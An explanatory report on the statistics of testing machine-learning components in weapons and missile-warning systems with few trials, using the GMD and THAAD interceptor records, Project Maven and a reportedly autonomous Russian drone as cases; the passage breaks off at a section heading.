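# Validating machine-learning components in weapons and early-warning systems with sparse test data

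## What is being tested, and why the tests are few

Test and evaluation means measuring a military system in trials and judging from the results whether it is fit for use. For most of its history, it covered hardware, or hardware run by software whose every rule engineers had written. Many newer weapons and warning systems also contain a learned component, which is software whose behaviour developers fitted to data by machine learning instead of writing it as rules. To find out whether such a system works, an armed force still has to fire the missile, fly the aircraft or wait for a launch to detect, and it often gets only a handful of attempts.

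### What a learned component does

In machine learning, developers run a model through many examples, correct its wrong outputs, and keep the resulting procedure instead of designing one themselves. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains the method in these terms and distinguishes it from older rule-based AI, which for a tester is "just software". Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's parameters. An image-recognition model may have hundreds of millions of them, and an engineer usually cannot tell what any one of them contributes to the task. Testers therefore learn how the model behaves mostly by running it.

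One job for such a model is recognising targets in images. A well-documented example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies computer vision to surveillance imagery. Maven is the main case study in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force. One lesson from the case is that models need retraining when conditions in the field change.

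Guidance is a narrower job. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module called the TFL-1. According to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian account of reporting by Business Insider, the operator picks a target, machine-vision software locks on and tracks it, and the drone can finish its attack even if jamming cuts the link. Some guidance modules of this sort run a pre-programmed routine with no AI. The descriptions come from users and makers and don't include measured hit rates.

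Learned components can also fly the vehicle. In July 2026 DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent had flown a modified F-16 fighter over Florida. According to Aerospace America, a test pilot took off, handed control to the software and took it back to land. It is less clear how well the agent would fight. DARPA's programme manager, Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, said that many hard questions remained about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

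The most contested job is choosing what to attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Autonomy means that people have handed a task over to a machine, and AI is one way for the machine to do it. An autonomous weapon can therefore run entirely on written rules. Weapons that a human aims can also contain learned components.

A Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 may have been a weapon with both properties. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, investigators who examined that drone and others like it found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two of the drones. Ukrainian officials say their experts viewed the terrain images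 and the code on the computer of the drone that struck the city, and that the code showed which kinds of target it would attack. They infer from these findings that the drone selected its final target by itself. The newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. Until then, according to Meduza, both sides had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target after an operator had chosen it.

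In a warning system, the typical task is classification. Software has to distinguish a missile's exhaust plume from a fire or a glint of sunlight in the detections from infrared satellites and ground radars, then work out what kind of missile it is and where it is going. The current American example is FORGE, the ground software that processes data from the US missile-warning satellites. Space Operations Command, the part of the Space Force that runs the satellites, states that its 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted the new processing software for operations on 23 September 2025. The contractor, SciTec (2025), says that the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and detects more and stealthier threats sooner. Neither Space Operations Command's announcement nor the one from Space Systems Command, which bought the software, mentions machine learning, so the claim that the fielded software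 uses it rests on SciTec's press release.

A year later, the Pentagon asked industry for more AI software, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The software would fuse satellite, radar and intelligence data and show results within five seconds. The Pentagon's stated reason was that existing tools struggle to separate closely spaced objects and to keep up with new threats. The software is still only a requirement, so it has no test record.

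### Three questions and the terms for answering them

People who say that a weapon "works" can mean that the component meets its specification, that the whole system does its mission, or that it avoids harmful errors. The Zaporizhzhia drone shows how these differ. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It may have done so accurately, but nobody outside the programme knows. The mission failed because, according to The Insider, the drone did not get round a building near the petrol station and exploded short of its target. It also killed a 19-year-old student and two other people. Better recognition of propane tanks would not obviously have helped them, because a drone that performed exactly to specification would still have blown up fuel tanks at a petrol station in a city.

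Each question also needs its own measurement. For the component, testers count correct labels on a set of images. For the mission, they count targets destroyed per attempt, which also depends on the airframe, fuse, crew and weather. For harmful errors, they count attacks on the wrong target, which an average can hide completely. A recogniser that labels 99 vehicles in 100 correctly scores 99%, even if every error is on an ambulance. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore calls for separate measurements of average and worst-case performance, probably by different methods.

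Militaries have traditionally split testing into two stages. Engineers run developmental tests during design to find faults and measure performance. In operational tests, representative users operate the system under representative conditions, so that testers can judge whether it works for its mission. The National Academies found no clear line between the two stages for AI, partly because the software keeps changing after it enters service. They also found that, as of 2023, the Air Force was testing its AI projects with ad hoc procedures and had not yet bought modern AI through a major acquisition programme.

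Reliability is the probability that the system does its task correctly on one demand, under stated conditions. A recogniser might be right 98 per cent of the time in clear daylight and 70 per cent of the time in fog. If nine missions in ten take place in clear daylight and the tenth in fog, its reliability is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.70, or about 95 per cent. If missions are split evenly between the two, it is 84 per cent. The software is the same in both cases, so a reliability figure has a definite meaning only for a given operational profile, which is the set of conditions a system meets in use and the frequency of each.

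Testers cannot observe reliability directly, so they count successes and failures and calculate a bound, for example that reliability is at least 80 per cent. The bound's confidence level is how often the same method would give a correct bound if the whole test series were repeated many times. It is unrelated to the scores in the "confidence-scored alerts" in the Pentagon's request to industry. Software attaches those scores to its individual outputs, and they can be high even when the output is wrong.

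### Why live data are scarce

A missile test normally uses up the missile. Interceptors such as the Patriot are expensive and always in short supply, as Military Times notes, so each one fired in a test leaves one fewer for air-defence crews. Aircraft can be flown again after a test. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) describes six F-16s modified to generate flight-test data at scale, an option that developers of single-use weapons do not have.

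Test ranges would limit live trials even if more money were available. A long-range missile needs a cleared corridor of air and of land or sea, and range officers will not approve a shot if a fault could carry the missile over a town. Testers cannot place real civilians beside a target to find out whether the weapon spares them, so live tests provide the least evidence about harmful errors. Safety measures also cut trials short. The U.S. Air Force keeps a pilot in the cockpit of each F-16 to monitor the agent. If the pilot takes over to keep the aircraft safe, testers cannot observe what the software would have done next.

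To test whether a component recognises a foreign missile or vehicle, testers need examples of it. The adversary won't supply them, so testers work from captured pieces, intelligence imagery and models. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Hetman describes AI in drones as a system that compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand, so someone must first obtain those examples. The enemy also reacts to the weapons used against it. Ukrainian drones acquired target lock largely because Russian jamming kept cutting the links to their operators, and a hit rate measured before the jamming would have been a poor predictor of performance in the months after it. An opponent who learns that a weapon relies on a camera can paint or cover its equipment, or build decoys.

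Secrecy further reduces the available test data. The three FORGE announcements promise greater accuracy and sensitivity but give no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of trials. Governments have obvious reasons to withhold these figures, but without them outside researchers cannot check the results or pool them with others.

The National Academies observe that data on unusual events are extremely hard to gather, and that simulation is the only source of data for scenarios that have not yet occurred. One such scenario is a large nuclear missile attack, which warning systems exist to detect.

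Even completed tests lose value when a learned component is retrained. If it performs badly in new conditions, the usual remedy is to retrain it on data from those conditions, and the National Academies treat the retrained model as a new version that needs to be evaluated again. Five successful shots with the old version are some evidence about the new one, but how much depends on how far the retraining changed the model's behaviour, which is hard to know without more shots.

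Combat is a poor source of test data, even in Ukraine, where drones fly in great numbers. Ukrainian officials said that some of the AI-equipped drones in the attack on Zaporizhzhia exploded while others failed to detonate, and an investigator working from wreckage can seldom tell whether the recognition software, the navigation or the fuse failed.

### Training data and test data

"Not enough data" can mean too little training data, the examples developers use to fit the model, or too little test data, the examples they keep apart and use only to measure it. Too little training data tends to produce a poor component, while too little test data leaves people unable to tell whether a component is poor.

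Training data and test data can run short independently. Software that learns to fly in a simulator can have as many practice flights as the computers allow, and the shortage begins when it moves, as Terry Wilson, deputy manager of the F-16 programme, put it in the DARPA announcement, "out of simulation and into the sky". With a newly discovered enemy missile, data is already short during training. If only twelve recordings of it exist, each one used for training leaves one fewer for testing. Using the same recordings for both would make the test unreliable, since the model may score well on them simply because developers fitted it to them. Organisers of public image-recognition contests guarded against this by withholding the correct labels of the test images and scoring the entries on their own server.

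The remedies for scarce training data and scarce test data also differ. Developers who lack training data can add synthetic images or altered copies of real ones, and if the component then does well in sound tests, it hardly matters that it was trained on artificial data. Synthetic test data provide weaker evidence, because a good score on them indicates real-world performance only to the extent that the simulation is realistic.

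The National Academies call a sample sound if it is a legitimate example of what the component will encounter, and a data set complete if its samples cover the whole range of possible inputs. They say completeness is distinctly harder to achieve. A thousand genuine photographs of a tank in a desert are all sound, but they are nearly useless as a test for a war in a northern winter.

### Ten thousand frames from five flights

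Test sets for image recognition often look larger than they are. Suppose testers fly a seeker, the camera in a missile's nose, past a target on five days and save 2,000 frames from each flight. They may report that the component labelled 97 per cent of the 10,000 images correctly, which sounds like a result from 10,000 trials, but the images come from only five flights.

It is not, because the frames from one flight share the same target, sun angle, haze, camera and approach path. If the component fails on one frame it will probably fail on the next, a fraction of a second later. Statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters like this:

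n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number from each flight, and ρ is the correlation between the results (right or wrong) on two frames from the same flight. n_eff is the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise estimate of accuracy. Its value for the five flights is as follows.

| Correlation within a flight (ρ) | Independent frames that the 10,000 are worth |
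|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 476 |
| 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 |

Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size. With ρ at 0.1, using a faster camera to double the number of frames per flight leaves the effective sample size at about 50, while spreading the original 10,000 frames over ten flights instead of five raises it to about 99. The formula assumes that flights are independent, which is often optimistic because testers tend to use the same range, the same target vehicle and the same few weeks of weather. Moreover, ρ has to be estimated from differences between flights, and five flights give only a rough estimate.

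Warning systems have the same problem, and their data are more lopsided. *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) summarises a workshop on detecting secret nuclear-weapons programmes. The workshop concluded that even a large volume of data is sparse when the events of interest are rare. The same applies to missile warning. Years of uneventful infrared imagery can show a great deal about how often the software raises false alarms, but almost nothing about whether it would detect a type of launch that appears only twice in the record.

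The 10,000 frames are still useful, because an engineer in developmental testing can search them for the moment when the lock slipped and find out why. But each flight produces only one result on whether the missile hits its target, so the five flights produced five results.

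## What a small number of test results can show

Suppose all five flights with the seeker had ended in a hit. The observed success rate would be 100 per cent, but a missile that hits only 63 per cent of the time would still hit five times out of five in about one series in ten. Five straight hits therefore rule out only reliabilities below 63 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence. This kind of calculation applies to any pass-or-fail test, provided certain assumptions about the trials hold.

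### Tests without a failure

Suppose each trial succeeds with probability R and no trial affects another. The chance that all n trials succeed is then Rⁿ. Testers who want to claim a reliability of at least R have to guard against the case in which the true figure is lower. A system that falls short of R would pass all n trials with a probability below Rⁿ. If the testers make n large enough that Rⁿ is no more than 1 − C, such a system will slip through at most that often, and they can make their claim with confidence C. Taking logarithms of Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C gives the number of trials they need:

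n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence, testers need 22 trials without a failure, because ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) is 21.9.

| Reliability to show | Trials at 80% confidence | Trials at 90% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 90% | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 32 | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 161 | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1,609 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

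Raising confidence from 90 to 95 per cent takes about 30 per cent more trials. Demonstrating higher reliability can take far more, because each tenfold cut in the failure rate multiplies the number of trials by about ten. For high reliabilities at 95 per cent confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300.

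A confidence level describes the test method rather than one particular missile, so 22 straight hits don't establish a 90 per cent probability that the missile is at least 90 per cent reliable. Calculating that probability also requires a starting assumption about the missile's reliability before the tests, which Bayesian methods supply.

A perfect record in a small number of tests can be too little evidence to show that a system meets even an ordinary reliability target. THAAD, a mobile American defence against short- and intermediate-range missiles, had made 16 intercepts in 16 attempts by August 2021, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021). That record shows a reliability of at least 83 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The 16 intercepts came from only 14 tests, since two of the tests had two targets each. If each test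 counts once, the lower bound drops to 81 per cent.

Tests of the Navy's SM-3 interceptor have the same limit. In the fiscal 2024 edition of *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), concluded that two current versions of the missile met their reliability thresholds, "but not with statistical confidence", because so few had been fired.

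### What a failure costs

If the testers are willing to tolerate one failure, a bad system has more ways to pass. It can succeed every time, or it can fail on any one of the n trials. The condition becomes:

Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

The second term is large, so the number of trials goes up sharply.

| Claim | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reliability at 90% confidence | 22 | 38 | 52 |
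| 95% reliability at 95% confidence | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% reliability at 95% confidence | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Testers have to set the number of shots and allowed misses before they start. Suppose they plan for 22 shots with no misses, miss once, and then decide to fire 16 more and accept the missile if all of those hit. The final score of 37 hits in 38 looks like a pass. But this two-stage procedure would accept a missile with a true hit rate of exactly 90 per cent about 14 times in 100, above the testers' stated limit of 10.

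Restarting the count is worse. After a failure, engineers normally find the cause and change the design, and the new design has not yet been tested. If they change nothing and keep restarting from zero, even a poor missile will eventually get the 22 hits in a row.

### Accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one

The failure-free rule limits the chance of accepting a bad system, which statisticians call the consumer's risk, but it does not limit the chance of rejecting a good one, the producer's risk. A missile with a true reliability of 95 per cent, above a 90 per cent requirement, has only a 32 per cent chance of getting through 22 shots without a miss.

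| Test plan | Accepts a missile that is 90% reliable | Rejects one that is 95% reliable | Rejects one that is 98% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 shots, no misses | 10% | 68% | 36% |
| 38 shots, at most one miss | 10% | 57% | 18% |
| 52 shots, at most two misses | 10% | 49% | 9% |

All three plans hold the consumer's risk at about 10 per cent, and the only way to also reduce the risk of rejecting good missiles is to fire more of them. A programme that can fire only five missiles can lower one risk only by raising the other. If it requires five hits, a missile that works 60 per cent of the time passes in 8 per cent of test series, but the programme also rejects 41 per cent of missiles that work 90 per cent of the time. If it requires only four hits, it rejects just 8 per cent of those good missiles, but the 60 per cent missile passes about a third of the time.

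No formula can settle whether it is worse to reject a good weapon or accept a bad one. Rejecting a good weapon causes an unnecessary redesign and leaves troops without it in the meantime. If a bad one is accepted, crews will rely on it in combat. Officials can at least state both risks before testing begins, because afterwards it is very easy to pick a threshold that the results meet.

### The exact interval

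Once a series contains several hits and several misses, testers usually want a range for the reliability instead of a single bound. The standard method comes from the statisticians C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson, who published it in 1934. For x successes in n trials, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is the reliability p_L at which x or more successes would turn up only 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper end is the reliability p_U at which x or fewer would turn up only 2.5 per cent of the time:

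Σ (k = x to n) (n choose k) p_L^k (1 − p_L)^(n−k) = 0.025

Σ (k = 0 to x) (n choose k) p_U^k (1 − p_U)^(n−k) = 0.025

A computer can solve both equations quickly. If every trial succeeds, the first equation simplifies to p_L^n = 0.025, which is the failure-free rule with the permitted error split equally between the two sides.

People call the interval exact because it uses binomial probabilities, whereas simpler formulas use a normal approximation that is poor when there are few tests. The interval contains the true reliability in at least 95 per cent of test series, whatever that reliability is. The percentage is usually somewhat higher, so the interval is a little wider than necessary.

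### Twenty tests of an interceptor

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the system meant to protect the United States from intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). A booster rocket launched from a silo in Alaska or California carries a small kill vehicle into space, where the vehicle finds and rams the incoming warhead. Public accounts of GMD describe no machine-learning component, but it is a useful case because the government bought and deployed it on the basis of a short series of very expensive tests with mixed results, and has published the result of each test up to 2021.

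Even counting the hits and misses takes some care. As of December 2018 the official tally was 10 hits in 18 attempts, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2019). In March 2019 the agency fired two interceptors at one target, and the tally became 12 in 19, apparently because the agency counted two hits but only one attempt. Its August 2021 list, which seems to be the latest it has published, contains 11 tests with a hit, eight with a miss, and one "no-test" in which the target malfunctioned and the agency launched no interceptor.

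In another test on 11 December 2023, soldiers hit an intermediate-range missile with an upgraded interceptor (U.S. Army, *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test*). American Machinist (2023) called it the programme's 13th intercept, which is consistent with counting the 2019 double shot as two hits. The counting rule changes the success percentage, but the percentage is weak evidence under either rule.

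| Way of counting | Hits | Success rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official tally, August 2021 | 12 of 19 | 63% | 38% to 84% |
| All tests listed in 2021, with the no-test as a failure | 11 of 20 | 55% | 32% to 77% |
| One result per test to December 2023, without the no-test | 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| One result per interceptor to December 2023, without the no-test | 13 of 21 | 62% | 38% to 82% |

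The third row is probably the fairest. Its interval covers hit rates from just over one in three to four in five, and the tests alone are not enough to distinguish a system at the low end from one at the high end.

More tests would narrow the range, but slowly. Estimating a success rate near 60 per cent to within ten percentage points either way takes about a hundred tests. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the cost of each GMD test at $200 million to $300 million and the pace at 20 tests in 25 years. At that pace, a hundred tests would take 125 years. Testing can go faster for other weapons. According to the same study, the Navy flew its Trident II missile dozens of times before deploying it in 1990 and still tests it about five times a year.

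The causes of the eight misses also matter when assessing one component rather than the whole system. According to the Missile Defense Agency, the interceptor never left the silo in two of them, once because of a faulty software configuration and once because a support arm did not retract. In three others the kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster. So in five of the eight failures the kill vehicle never got a chance to steer towards its target. It had that chance in the other 15 tests and succeeded in 12, which gives an interval of 52 to 96 per cent. Its success rate is higher than the whole system's, but it is based on even fewer tests.

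### Four assumptions behind the interval

All these figures rest on four assumptions, all of them questionable for the GMD record: the trials are independent, the system stays the same throughout, the test conditions are drawn from the operational profile, and each test is correctly scored as a hit or a miss.

If the trials were independent, some misses should appear singly among the hits. The agency's eight misses came in groups of two, three and three, and the 20 results form seven streaks in all. A random shuffle of 12 hits and eight misses produces seven or fewer streaks only about 7 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence against independence, and 20 results could hardly provide better. But grouped failures are plausible because tests close together in time share designs, suppliers and procedures, and a fault in any of these stays until somebody finds it. If the results are correlated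 in this way, the 20 tests provide less information than 20 independent ones would, and the true interval is wider.

The system also changed between tests. In the first successful intercept, in 1999, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to its target before the kill vehicle took over, according to *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS. The June 2014 test used a second-generation kill vehicle, according to *Syring*, a Pentagon news item on DVIDS. By 2023 the agency was flying an upgraded version of that vehicle on a booster that could release it after two stages instead of three.

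Supporters of the system can fairly object that tests of the early prototypes are weak evidence about the interceptors in the silos today. The four tests since 2014 were all hits. But if the other 16 are dropped, the exact interval for the hit rate is wide, from 40 to 100 per cent. A system that works 60 per cent of the time would produce four straight hits in about 13 series out of 100. The starting point is also suspect, since it falls right after the last failure. Anyone who picks the start of a series after seeing the results can find a flawless run in almost any record, and the stated confidence no longer holds. A change of design would be a better starting point, but it would leave fewer than four tests, because the four did not all use the same version of the kill vehicle.

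The intercept count will soon start again at zero with the replacement, called the Next Generation Interceptor, even though it will share some radars and command software with GMD. Novelly (2026) reported in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that, as of August 2026, the new interceptor had passed two key tests but not yet its design review.

THAAD has the same problem despite its perfect test record. DOT&E noted in its fiscal 2024 assessment that the agency had last flight-tested a THAAD interceptor in fiscal 2019 and would not do so again until fiscal 2027. Meanwhile, the agency kept changing the system's software and the radar's hardware. THAAD batteries have since fought in the defence of Israel, which provides evidence unavailable from a test range, but DOT&E still wants proper operational tests of the updates.

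Critics of GMD attack the third assumption most, because the agency chose its test conditions carefully. According to the American Physical Society, the agency scheduled every successful intercept test for an hour when the target would be fully sunlit against a dark background. Only two tests used a target with the range of an ICBM, and none used several attacking missiles at once. When the agency added decoys, it made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor beforehand to use the difference. As of 2021, no test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures. A real attacker would presumably choose the launch time and the decoys' appearance to its own advantage.

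Testers can't use results from deliberately easy or deliberately hard tests in the formulas above, though both kinds of test are reasonable for other purposes. Easy tests help engineers learn early in development whether a thing can work at all, and hard ones help them find faults. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) distinguish between testing software to assess its reliability and testing it to find bugs. Reliability testing draws its cases from the operational profile, so that situations appear about as often as they would in use, while testing for bugs concentrates on cases where failures seem likely. They describe reliability testing of this kind as established practice for conventional software but still at an early stage for machine learning, where they knew of only two recent studies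 that explicitly used an operational profile.

Scoring errors matter most when the claimed reliability is high. If a referee scores one trial in a hundred wrongly, the errors barely affect a claim of 60 per cent, but they make it impossible to establish 99.9 per cent. In missile tests, the usual difficulty is deciding what counts as a success or a failure. The Missile Defense Agency lists its September 2006 GMD test as a hit, although an intercept was not an objective of that flight. In tests of the Navy's Aegis system, operator error meant that one missile was never launched and another turned away from its target, and the agency counts both as failures. The system failed in those tests but the missile did not, so the right score depends on whether the tester is judging the system or the missile.

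### What the assessors made of the record

The fiscal 2025 edition of DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* reports that GMD has demonstrated that it can defend the country from a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, if all the supporting sensors are working. It also says that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate one new capability rather than to be operationally realistic. It lists no live GMD intercept attempt for that year. In a June 2025 test, a new radar tracked an ICBM-like target, but GMD only simulated firing at it.

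The American Physical Society's study group was much harsher, concluding that nobody has shown GMD to be reliably effective "even in carefully scripted tests" and that the system would probably do badly in battle.

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. DOT&E says that the system has demonstrated a capability, and one successful intercept under given conditions is enough to show that an intercept is possible under them. The physicists deny that the system is reliable, which is a claim about how often it works. Twelve hits in 20 tests support both statements. The two sides disagree about real combat, where the physicists' pessimism rests mainly on physics, because a light decoy in space flies just like a heavy warhead. The hit rate does little to strengthen or weaken that argument.

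The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has mostly criticised how the programme is run and how much testing it does. After three straight failures between 2010 and 2013, Congress ordered the Pentagon to explain how it would fix the system. The Pentagon responded seven months late, and GAO found that the response lacked the detail Congress needed to judge the programme's effectiveness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. GAO later reported that the agency had not completed its planned flight, ground or cyber tests in fiscal 2022, according to Airforce Technology.

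The Missile Defense Agency says that flight tests provide data to anchor models and simulations, which it then uses to verify performance. It has never argued that the hit rate alone is enough to show that the system works, but it says that testing to date has given it confidence in the system's basic design and effectiveness. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat* reports that Vice Adm. James Syring, the agency's director in 2017, said the first test against an ICBM-class target was realistic and replicated a threat that worried the agency.

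The argument about models is sound in principle. A test flight yields thousands of measurements of temperature, thrust and position as well as a single hit or miss, and engineers can learn a lot from them. But the conclusions then depend on the models being accurate, and DOT&E still finds significant gaps in the independent checking of those models. Syring's point, even if fully accepted, applies to only one of the 20 tests.

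The agency now promises to test more. Collins (2026), its current director, told a House subcommittee in April that it would offer test opportunities at least every quarter, combining flight, ground and cyber tests. This would help, but the opportunities cover the whole American missile-defence network, and Collins did not say how many GMD intercepts they would include. Even with four successful GMD intercepts a year and a single unchanged design, reaching 22 would take five and a half years.

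### Failure rates too low to test

GMD has had few tests because they take money and time, and a rich enough government could in principle pay for enough of them. Two papers published in 1993 dealt with claims that no budget can test. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, wrote about software that keeps aircraft in the air, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, wrote about critical software in general. The standard example was the requirement that an airliner's flight controls fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours of flight.

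For a system that runs continuously, the failure-free rule turns into a number of hours. If λ is the failure rate per hour, testers need

t ≥ −ln(1 − C) / λ

hours without a failure. With λ at one in a billion and C at 95 per cent, that comes to about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies side by side cuts it to 340 years, and every copy would have to experience realistic flying the whole time.

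Littlewood and Strigini argued that if someone knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again is only about one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give about an even chance of another thousand, and almost no evidence about the next million. They also considered other evidence that developers offer, such as good development practice, success with earlier products and mathematical proof. They thought each could add something, but not enough to bridge a gap of several powers of ten.

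Building a system from redundant programs doesn't reduce the testing needed to show that it is extremely reliable. If three separately written programs each fail once in a thousand demands, and they fail independently, all three will fail together only once in a billion. Each program would need only about 3,000 failure-free trials. Butler and Finelli argued that the whole gain depends on the assumption of independence. Different teams may misread the same specification or make mistakes on the same hard case, causing several programs to fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. To show by testing that such joint failures are as rare as one in a billion, testers would have to watch for them for as long as they would have had to test the complete system.

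Few weapons have to hit their targets 999,999,999 times in a billion, and GMD's record shows that a government will accept a far lower rate. Limits on harmful errors can be much stricter than requirements for hits. Suppose an armed force requires that a target recogniser select a protected object, such as an ambulance, no more than once in 100,000 engagements. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, it would need nearly 300,000 independent test engagements without one such error. A computer can process that many stored images in an afternoon, but the images would have to be independent of one another, typical of a future war and all correctly labelled.

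## When a weapon of modest reliability is good enough

Whether a hit rate is high enough depends on the mission, the consequences of a miss and what the troops would otherwise use. If a miss wastes only a cheap drone and the crew can launch another, 57 per cent may be acceptable. For an interceptor aimed at a nuclear warhead, the same rate is alarming, though still better than having no interceptor.

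How well the commander knows the hit rate also matters. A commander who knows that a missile hits 57 per cent of the time can assign four of them to an important target. One who believes, without test evidence, that it hits 95 per cent of the time will probably assign one, and if the true rate is 40 per cent, the target will usually survive. One missile that really hit 95 per cent of the time would be about as likely to hit the target as four at 57 per cent, so the less reliable missile is the better buy only if it costs less than about a quarter as much.

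President Donald Trump made this kind of mistake in October 2017, when he said that US missiles could knock out an incoming missile "97 percent of the time" and that two of them would be sure to do it. Grego (2017) replied in *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time* that GMD's interceptors had hit in only half of their tests. The analysts Ankit Panda and Vipin Narang, quoted on the blog romeosquared.eu (2017), put the single-shot figure at 57 per cent and observed that Trump's claim was almost correct for four interceptors per warhead. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) had already inferred that official claims of effectiveness in the "high 90s" assumed four shots per target. If each interceptor worked 97 per cent of the time, two would stop a warhead 99.9 per cent of the time, but at 57 per cent each, they would stop it only 82 per cent of the time. Grego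 worried that leaders who overrate a defence may take risks that make them need it.

### Four shots at one target

If each shot hits with probability p and the shots are independent, the chance that at least one of n shots hits is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each shot has a 57 per cent chance of hitting, four shots all miss with probability 0.43⁴, or about 0.03, so a salvo of four succeeds about 97 per cent of the time. A crew that can see the result of each shot before firing the next gets the same 97 per cent with 1.7 missiles on average, because it can usually stop early. This method, called shoot-look-shoot, requires time between shots and a reliable way to tell whether the target has been destroyed.

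The formula fails if one cause can defeat every shot. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, gives such causes a factor of their own:

K = (1 − c) × P(at least one hit, if no shared failure occurs)

Here K is the probability of destroying the target, and c is the probability of a common-cause failure that affects all the shots. For example, the radar may lose the target, or the software may misclassify the warhead as a decoy.

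Suppose that c is 20 per cent, so that every shot misses in a fifth of engagements, while the hit rate of single shots, averaged over all engagements, is still 57 per cent. Each shot in the other 80 per cent of engagements must then hit with probability 0.57 / 0.8, or about 71 per cent. At least one of four shots hits in 99.3 per cent of those engagements, so K is 0.8 × 0.993, or about 79 per cent. Firing forty interceptors instead of four would raise K only to 80 per cent.

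| Assumption | One shot | Four shots |
|---|---|---|
| Independent shots | 57% | 97% |
| Shared cause defeats all shots in 20% of engagements | 57% | 79% |
| Independent shots, hit rate at its lower confidence limit | 34% | 81% |
| Lower limit and shared cause together | 34% | 71% |

The 57 per cent figure matches GMD's record to December 2023, which is 12 hits in 21 tests if the no-test counts as a failure. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that record starts at 34 per cent. With fewer tests, the salvo figure becomes much less certain. Four hits in seven tests is also 57 per cent, but the lower limit falls to 18 per cent. At that rate, at least one of four independent shots would hit only 56 per cent of the time. With 57 hits in 100 tests, the lower limit would be 47 per cent, and at that rate the same salvo would succeed 92 per cent of the time.

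Shared causes of failure matter even more when several warheads arrive together. Suppose a defence fires four interceptors at each of five warheads. If each shot independently has a 57 per cent chance of hitting, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is about 16 per cent, and the chance that all five do is about one in 21 million. If a shared cause disables all 20 interceptors in a fifth of attacks, all five warheads get through at least one time in five.

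Testers cannot distinguish these two defences by firing single interceptors on separate days, since both hit 57 per cent of the time. They would have to fire salvos of at least two. In two-shot salvos, both shots would miss in 18 per cent of tests if they were independent and in 27 per cent if they had the shared cause. Testers would need about 150 such tests to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and nobody is going to pay for that many tests of GMD.

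Testers sometimes find a shared fault directly, which takes much less testing than inferring it from statistics. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, a GMD interceptor reportedly failed in one test because of a battery problem that apparently affected every interceptor of both types then in service. Earlier tests had not revealed the problem, and this one did only because it put more stress on the interceptor. The Missile Defense Agency then said it would fix all the affected interceptors.

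The salvo formula also requires the hit rate in combat, which may be far below the rate on a test range. Wilkening puts the Patriot's hit rate in the 1991 Gulf War at between 9 and 25 per cent, and possibly lower. Four independent shots at those rates would hit at least once between 31 and 68 per cent of the time.

### Copies of one model

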